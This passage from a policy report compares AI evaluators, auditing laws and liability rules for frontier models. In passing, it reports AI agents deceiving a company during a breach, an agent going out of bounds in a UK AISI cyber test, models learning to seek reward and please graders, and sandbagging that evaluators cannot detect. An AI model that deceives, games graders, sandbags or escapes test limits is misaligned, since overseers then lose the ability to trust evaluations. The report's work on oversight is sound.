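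Kalkar and colleagues argue that such self-regulation could devalue IVOs, because companies would still choose and pay their own evaluators. The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI has linked its agreements with embedded assessors to its commitments under it. But OpenAI could narrow or end the assessors' work without breaking any law.

### What a designation body has to do

An auditor's licence means little unless someone checks the auditor's competence and can revoke the licence. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designation body approve IVOs for particular kinds of work, so an organisation that can judge AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically qualify to test hacking ability. Several specialists could also apply together, with one responsible for the result, which would suit a field where few organisations can test both biology and cyber skills. SB 813 contains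 no such categories, though California's agency could probably add them.

A new designation body would have to start with what it can already check, including staff expertise, written procedures, conflicts of interest and the security of confidential information. It could add requirements as researchers establish which test methods work.

After designation, the body would review samples of each IVO's work and either accept it, accept it with corrections or find it seriously deficient. An IVO with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments and could lose its status. The intermediate penalties matter because there are few evaluators. If only one approved IVO can test whether AI models help with biological weapons, the authority will hesitate to remove it, and the IVO will know this.

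Kalkar and colleagues also think the designation body should not carry out evaluations, because doing so could create a conflict of interest. CAISI already tests models. If it also licensed IVOs, it might have to judge an IVO whose findings contradicted its own.

Disputes over access need a quick decision. Kalkar and colleagues propose arbitration in which a company that objects to an IVO's request would have to offer an alternative, such as letting the IVO read logs in a secure room instead of taking copies. If the IVO refused, the arbitrator would decide whether the alternative was good enough. Similarly, under the EU's Digital Services Act, a large online platform can ask to amend a researcher's request for data if the platform offers another way to meet it.

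Neither Illinois nor California has created such an arbitrator. An auditor in Illinois who doesn't get the necessary records can describe the gap in the report. The attorney general could also argue in court that an audit without the required access does not satisfy the Act, but by then the model might be obsolete.

### Catastrophic risks or everyday harms

Kalkar and colleagues object that American laws concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophic risks, and neglect the harm AI does in ordinary use. The same model can draft emails or screen job applicants, and perhaps only the second needs an independent check. An audit of the model alone cannot establish whether an employer's screening system treats applicants fairly, because this also depends on the employer's data and settings, and on how managers use the scores. Papakonstantinou and colleagues likewise criticise evaluations that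 measure a model's outputs before release instead of its effects on people afterwards.

Developers also influence which dangers the laws cover. Kalkar and colleagues cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most harm from AI would not reach that level. The breach of Hugging Face, for example, caused no known deaths or damage on that scale. Under Illinois law, OpenAI might have had to report the breach only if its agents had deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

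There is still a good case for starting with frontier models. A dangerous ability in one model can reach every product built on it, and some of the possible harms would be irreversible. Few companies meet the Illinois thresholds, so a small profession could audit them all. If 40 evaluation organisations each did five audits a year, the total of 200 would be plenty for frontier developers but far too few for every business that uses AI. New York's experience also suggests that a law based on how companies use a tool is harder to enforce than one based on computing power and revenue.

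Kalkar and colleagues partly agree. They do not think every AI tool needs an IVO, and they cite a survey in which respondents found IVOs useful mainly where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse". But a person wrongly denied benefits may suffer severe harm even if no one would call it a catastrophe.

Because evaluators are scarce, mandatory audits should probably begin with frontier developers, while pilots like Connecticut's develop methods for auditing AI in everyday use. These pilots will need information from developers. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely data. They propose requiring developers to share information about their models with the IVOs that evaluate products built on those models, which would make audits of everyday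 systems more useful without requiring one for every system.

### Protection from lawsuits

A voluntary scheme has to offer companies some benefit. Fathom lists protection from claims for damages, a competitive advantage and insurance cover as possible incentives. Fathom was also the source of California's bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

The 2025 version of that bill would have let private organisations certify that developers exercised "heightened care" (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813*). Organisations applying for this role would have audited their own independence from industry. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* reports that certification might have protected developers from liability. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, so a court can count a careful audit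 in the company's favour and still find the company liable.

Whether passing an audit makes a company immune from damages or only improves its chances in court affects how much it spends on safety. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm, and the victims would win in court 80% of the time. Its expected damages are $16 million a year. A safeguard that costs $5 million and halves the chance of harm would save $8 million, so it is worth buying. If passing an audit made the company immune, the safeguard would save nothing in damages, and the company would have little financial reason to buy it unless the auditor insisted. If the audit only reduced the victims' chance of winning to 60%, the safeguard would still save $6 million, which is more than its cost.

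Full immunity would therefore weaken protection against every danger the auditor failed to consider. It would also make a favourable report much more valuable to the company, which would increase the pressure on an auditor the company chose and paid. A pooled fund would reduce this pressure but would not restore the company's incentive to look for dangers the auditor missed.

Some protection may still be sensible. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a risk a company has documented but not fixed can harm it more in court than one it never acknowledged, so a company that commissions a thorough audit may give future opponents a list of its weaknesses. Legislators could limit the use of an audit's findings against a company that promptly fixed the problems. They could deny this protection to a company that withheld information from the auditor, and end it when the company substantially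 changes the model.

The Great American AI Act would make auditors (IVOs) immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without this protection, small nonprofits might refuse the work, since one large claim could bankrupt them. But the immunity would also cover carelessness, such as signing a report without reading the logs. The main deterrent would then be the threat of losing a licence. Compulsory insurance with a cap on damages would protect small evaluators while keeping some financial cost for careless work.

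## How the cases compare and why practice lags behind design

Each of the American laws secures only some of the conditions for trustworthy evaluation. The other cases are uneven too, as the table shows.

For organisations, the marks show what evaluators had in practice. For AEF-1, the European Commission's powers and the American laws, they show what the text secures, whether or not anyone has used it. The marks for time are based on the 20 business days that AEF-1 says evaluators often need. Safe operation means isolating and monitoring the systems under test. Gujarat's reformed audits are the only case from outside AI.

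| Case | Independence | Access | Time | Staffing | Methods | Safe operation | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Partly met: ignores pending job offers | Partly met: internals optional | Partly met: cannot bind developers | Unknown: summaries give no staffing rule | Partly met: disclosure, not validation | Not met: no containment rule | Partly met: cannot bind developers |
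| METR's tests of OpenAI's models | Partly met: no fees, but needs invitations | Partly met: raw reasoning, no known right to train | Not met: three weeks at most where known | Partly met: skilled but small | Partly met: tasks too short for Sol | Unknown: no outside check | Not met: OpenAI could block reports |
| UK AISI | Partly met: tax-funded, but needs goodwill | Partly met: by agreement only | Not met: under a week in one known test | Met: over 100 technical staff | Partly met: scoring errors | Not met: no live monitoring in July 2026 | Partly met: some models unnamed |
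| CAISI | Partly met: no fees, but promotes industry | Partly met: by agreement only | Unknown: no recent reports | Not met: small budget, departures | Unknown: no recent reports | Unknown: no recent reports | Not met: stopped publishing |
| European Commission | Partly met: experts may join developers later | Partly met: broad, but weak before release | Met: Commission sets the length | Unknown: contractors untried | Unknown: no evaluation announced | Unknown: no evaluation announced | Partly met: no duty to publish |
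| Irregular's cyber tests | Not met: developers are its customers | Unknown: terms not public | Not met: 48 to 72 hours | Unknown: no figures | Partly met: many runs, faulty setup | Not met: open connection | Partly met: waited for customers |
| Review of the Hugging Face breach | Partly met: unpaid, but OpenAI limited scope | Partly met: no searches of its own | Not met: six days | Partly met: three reviewers | Partly met: AI did most of the reading | Met: worked from records | Not met: OpenAI could remove most evidence |
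| Accenture at Anthropic | Not met: Anthropic pays | Unknown: promised, not confirmed | Unknown: details unsettled | Unknown: money pledged, team unclear | Unknown: no known results | Unknown: no known results | Unknown: rules unsettled |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Partly met: OpenAI must agree the scope | Partly met: selected records and staff | Met: four months | Met: six people | Unknown: no results yet | Unknown: no results yet | Partly met: redactions, but no general veto |
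| Gujarat's reformed audits | Met: random assignment, central pay | Met: three visits a year | Met: fee covered the work | Met: more volunteers than needed | Met: repeatable measurements | Unknown: not studied | Partly met: reports went to the regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Partly met: company chooses and pays | Met: right to necessary records | Unknown: first audits in 2028 | Partly met: nobody confirms competence | Partly met: company writes much of the standard | Unknown: no model tests required | Partly met: company redacts the report |
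| California SB 813 | Partly met: criteria still to come | Not met: no right of access | Unknown: criteria not written | Partly met: criteria still to come | Unknown: criteria not written | Unknown: criteria not written | Partly met: no duty to publish findings |

In the eleven AI cases, only six of the 77 cells are rated "met" and 23 are rated "unknown". No AI case fully meets the conditions on independence, methods or freedom to publish.

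### The hardest judgements

Although METR's reports are unusually frank, it gets "not met" for freedom to publish because OpenAI has a contractual right to block parts of them. Apollo gets "partly met" because it can state a conclusion even if OpenAI removes the evidence for it.

The Commission's access was also hard to judge. On paper, it can demand more access than any other evaluator in the table, and its mark would be "met" if the table covered only released models. But its claim to access is much weaker before release, when a bad result could still keep a model from reaching the public.

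The marks for time are based on the assumption that evaluators want to support a reassuring conclusion. This matters because showing that a model is dangerous can take much less time.

UK AISI meets the staffing condition. Nobody was watching its cyber test when an agent went out of bounds, but it had enough staff to monitor the test, so this counts as a failure of safe operation.

An "unknown" does not count as a pass or a failure, since CAISI may be doing excellent tests and Accenture may already have all the access it needs. Better reporting would resolve many of the unknowns. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a structured format in which evaluators state their main claims and justify each one, and finds that most existing regulations and frameworks lack guidance on rigorous reporting.

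### Five explanations for the lag

People noticed the gap between principles and practice well before the incidents of 2026. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) described it as a known problem in AI ethics and a worse one for the newer methods of auditing safety. The gap has at least five plausible explanations.

One explanation is that developers control access and can refuse it. METR's dependence on invitations supports this. The European Commission is a counterexample, because it has had a legal right of access since August 2026 but had announced no evaluation by early December. Four months is a short time for a new authority, so this is modest evidence, but it suggests that access alone is not enough.

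Developers also don't hold all the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish upstream information, about how a developer built and tested a system, from downstream information, about what happens when people use it. Schools that use an AI tutor, for example, would hold any complaints and records of pupils' use that had been collected. An evaluator with access to all the developer's files might therefore still not know whether the tutor works.

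Release schedules may also leave too little time for testing, which could explain why Irregular's rounds lasted two or three days. But they do not explain why OpenAI first offered two days to the reviewers of the Hugging Face breach, who were studying something that had already happened.

The schedules are demanding but not impossible. Kalkar and colleagues cite a tracker in which a leading developer's releases are about two months apart on average. At that pace, five developers would release 30 models a year. Testing each for 20 business days would take one team 600 working days. A team works about 220 days a year, so three teams could cover one type of risk, provided the releases did not all come at once and developers waited for the results.

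The shortage of skilled staff and steady money explains much of CAISI's weakness, and it affects legislatures too. Drew Dickinson, who works for the Virginia legislature's research commission, told lawmakers in October that their bill-drafting agency has "limited technology law expertise". He added that such expertise is expensive and that hiring outside lawyers might be more cost-effective, according to Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026). Accenture's work at Anthropic is the clearest case against this explanation, because ample money doesn't make Accenture independent of the company that pays it.

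Evaluation methods may be too immature to standardise. METR's failure to get a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol supports this. Evaluators have long known about the problem. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* lists a January 2024 article calling for a "Science of Evals", with rigorous processes to increase confidence in the results. The same list includes a July 2026 paper on why better behaviour can be hard to interpret. Visible misbehaviour is falling in frontier models, but Apollo found that reinforcement learning in production makes models seek reward more. Some models may therefore only be getting better at producing what graders reward.

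Irregular's tests count against this explanation, because checking for an open internet connection needs no new science. Removing a developer's veto from a contract doesn't need new science either.

Finally, enforcement of the conditions is absent or weak. Under AEF-1, evaluators vouch for their own compliance. Gujarat's old system had a regulator that could ban dishonest auditors, but auditors still reported false readings. New York's Local Law 144 also has an enforcer, but it mostly waited for complaints. An enforcer makes little difference if it rarely checks and auditors still earn more by being lenient.

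Some of these explanations overlap: developers can refuse access because nobody obliges them to grant it, and release dates cut tests short only because developers may release a model before testing is finished. A law requiring an adequate outside test before release would deal with much of both problems. It would not create evaluators or better methods, and at first it would make the staff shortage worse. The lack of an enforceable duty therefore seems the best explanation for the marks on access, time and publication. Scarce staff and immature methods would probably limit evaluators under any law.

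### Three kinds of gap

Some conditions are missing from the design itself. SB 813 gives IVOs no access to records, Illinois does not protect employees who speak frankly to an auditor, and OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire does not separate evaluation from advice. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, drawing on similar American rules for financial auditors. Adding a missing condition requires rewriting the law, standard or contract, which costs little, although developers may resist it. More funding would not help, because a richer IVO in California would still have no right to see a company's logs.

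Other conditions exist on paper, but nobody funds or enforces them. Gujarat's statewide reform lacked the repeat on-site measurements, and Illinois requires competent auditors without giving any public body the job of confirming their competence. Closing these gaps requires a budget, inspectors, penalties large enough for a company to notice, and new institutions. Kalkar and colleagues want accredited bodies to certify individual evaluators, with periodic renewal to keep their knowledge current. They also want research institutes to check whether test methods work, and an outside auditor to examine the evaluation fund's accounts every year and publish the results. The federal bills could widen the gap between design and practice by giving an understaffed CAISI more duties.

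Even with an enforcer, current science could not meet some of the conditions. No case is an exact example, because no authority has yet enforced a demanding evaluation of a frontier model. The European Commission comes closest, because even with full access to a model, it has no reliable way to rule out deception by the model or its developer.

Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and developers to fund research that would make their two highest assurance levels feasible and affordable, and they want the leading companies to take part in early trials. In the meantime, a law can require only what evaluators can do, and Kalkar and colleagues would require an IVO to disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a question. They point to forensic science, where reviewers examine the evidence behind a technique, what it can establish and the conditions under which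 it works.

The wrong remedy can do harm or have no effect. If a regulator punished evaluators for missing sandbagging that nobody knows how to detect, evaluators would have a reason to overstate their certainty. Ten years of research would do nothing about a contract that lets a developer block a report. Adan and colleagues similarly argue that arrangements that look alike in their African cases can have different causes, and that treating all of them as a shortage of resources leaves no clear remedy.

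### A survey on what makes verification credible

In 2026 Alaina Smith, Jasmine McKenzie and Maurice Jones asked people what would make independent verification credible, for a report to Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. The Virginia General Assembly has ordered the commission to study how other states assess AI and what a system of IVOs would cost. If the commission recommends such a system, it must also consider whether the state could license IVOs and which agency would do it.

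Kalkar and colleagues report that respondents ranked technical expertise first and saw IVOs as useful mainly for high-risk uses of AI or where existing oversight falls short. Respondents rated a combination of IVOs and other mechanisms "at least as favorably" as IVOs alone for catching real harms. According to the report, an IVO would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" if it saw only what the developer chose to show.

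Kalkar and colleagues do not say how many people responded or how Smith, McKenzie and Jones chose them, so readers cannot tell how widely people hold these views. A sample of mostly engineers might rank technical skill first for reasons that would not persuade a judge or a teacher. The paper and the survey also shouldn't count as two independent sources, though their connection doesn't make the findings wrong. Smith and McKenzie are research associates at Virginia State University's Center for Responsible AI, according to the university's *Center for Responsible AI Staff* page. Gabriella Waters, one of Kalkar's co-authors, was the centre's first director, according to the university's *Center for Responsible AI (CRAI)*.

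The survey also measured opinions, and the cases suggest that skill may matter less than respondents thought. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly when someone other than the companies they audited assigned and paid them. UK AISI has some of the most skilled staff in the field and still ran an unsafe test. Skill is necessary, since an unskilled evaluator would miss a dangerous ability even if it was independent. But respondents may have ranked skill first partly because they could imagine a lack of it more easily than a bad contract.

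Virginia may not act on the findings soon. Cliff Hayes, who chairs the commission, told Radio IQ that the state would regulate AI in 2027. He named chatbots, children's safety online and privacy as the subjects.

### Whether early audits give false assurance

Some critics think formal audits should wait until the methods are better, because a weak audit can do more harm than none. In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, the evaluator Apollo Research also lists false confidence and "safety washing" as possible limitations of audits. Safety washing is when a company uses an audit to look safer than it is.

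Suppose auditors examine 100 AI products, 20 of which have a serious fault. If a weak audit finds six of the faults and the companies fix them, 14 faulty products pass. Without the audit, customers would have used 20 faulty products. But if they trust the audit and use every product 50% more, their exposure is the same as using 21 faulty products at the old rate, so the audit has made them slightly worse off. If the audit had found 18 of the faults, customers would have to use the products ten times as much to lose the benefit.

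Checks on the tests themselves can go wrong as well. Auditors sometimes change a benchmark's questions slightly to see whether the results hold. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) identifies five faults that can alter or reverse such an audit's conclusion without anyone noticing. For example, software that should change the questions may leave them unchanged, which would make the benchmark look more stable than it is. The researchers audited five safety benchmarks on two open-weight models and applied a six-point check to their own work. None of the ten combinations confirmed the benchmark's validity. The study is small and covers benchmarks, not whole companies, but a regulator that relied on such audits could easily approve a test because of a software error.

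Defenders of early audits reply that institutions learn only by operating. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They designed a process in which an assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people an AI system affects, compares the work with a list of good practices and recommends improvements. They tried it on a private company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts.

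The trials uncovered problems specific to each system. The researchers also learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters. But they were testing their own process on two systems, neither a frontier model, and they say the process needs larger and longer studies.

Kim and colleagues also suggest a compromise between auditing now and waiting. They distinguish audits, which usually look for violations after a system is in use, from assurance, which can begin during development and aims to improve the system. Evaluators could practise through voluntary assurance before courts or buyers relied on their verdicts. A developer could still advertise its participation, so evaluators would have to make clear that the work was a trial.

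The cases give some support to both sides. METR got better access over successive tests of OpenAI's models, and Apollo got better publication terms than METR and Redwood had in the summer pilot. Neither improvement would have been likely if evaluators had waited for mature methods. UK AISI and Irregular changed their safety rules after their tests went wrong, although other people bore the consequences of those failures.

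Gujarat and New York are evidence for the critics. Gujarat's auditors had more than a decade of practice before the experiment and were still reporting dirty plants as clean. New York's law has produced few published audits. In both places, the people in charge rarely compared what auditors or employers reported with an independent check, so they learned little from experience.

Early audits therefore seem worth having if someone repeats part of the work and publishes any errors. They would also give less false assurance if each report stated its assurance level and auditors could return a verdict of "insufficient evidence". Legislators should be slower to let a company use a favourable audit as a defence in court, because if the audit was wrong, the people harmed would also lose their compensation.
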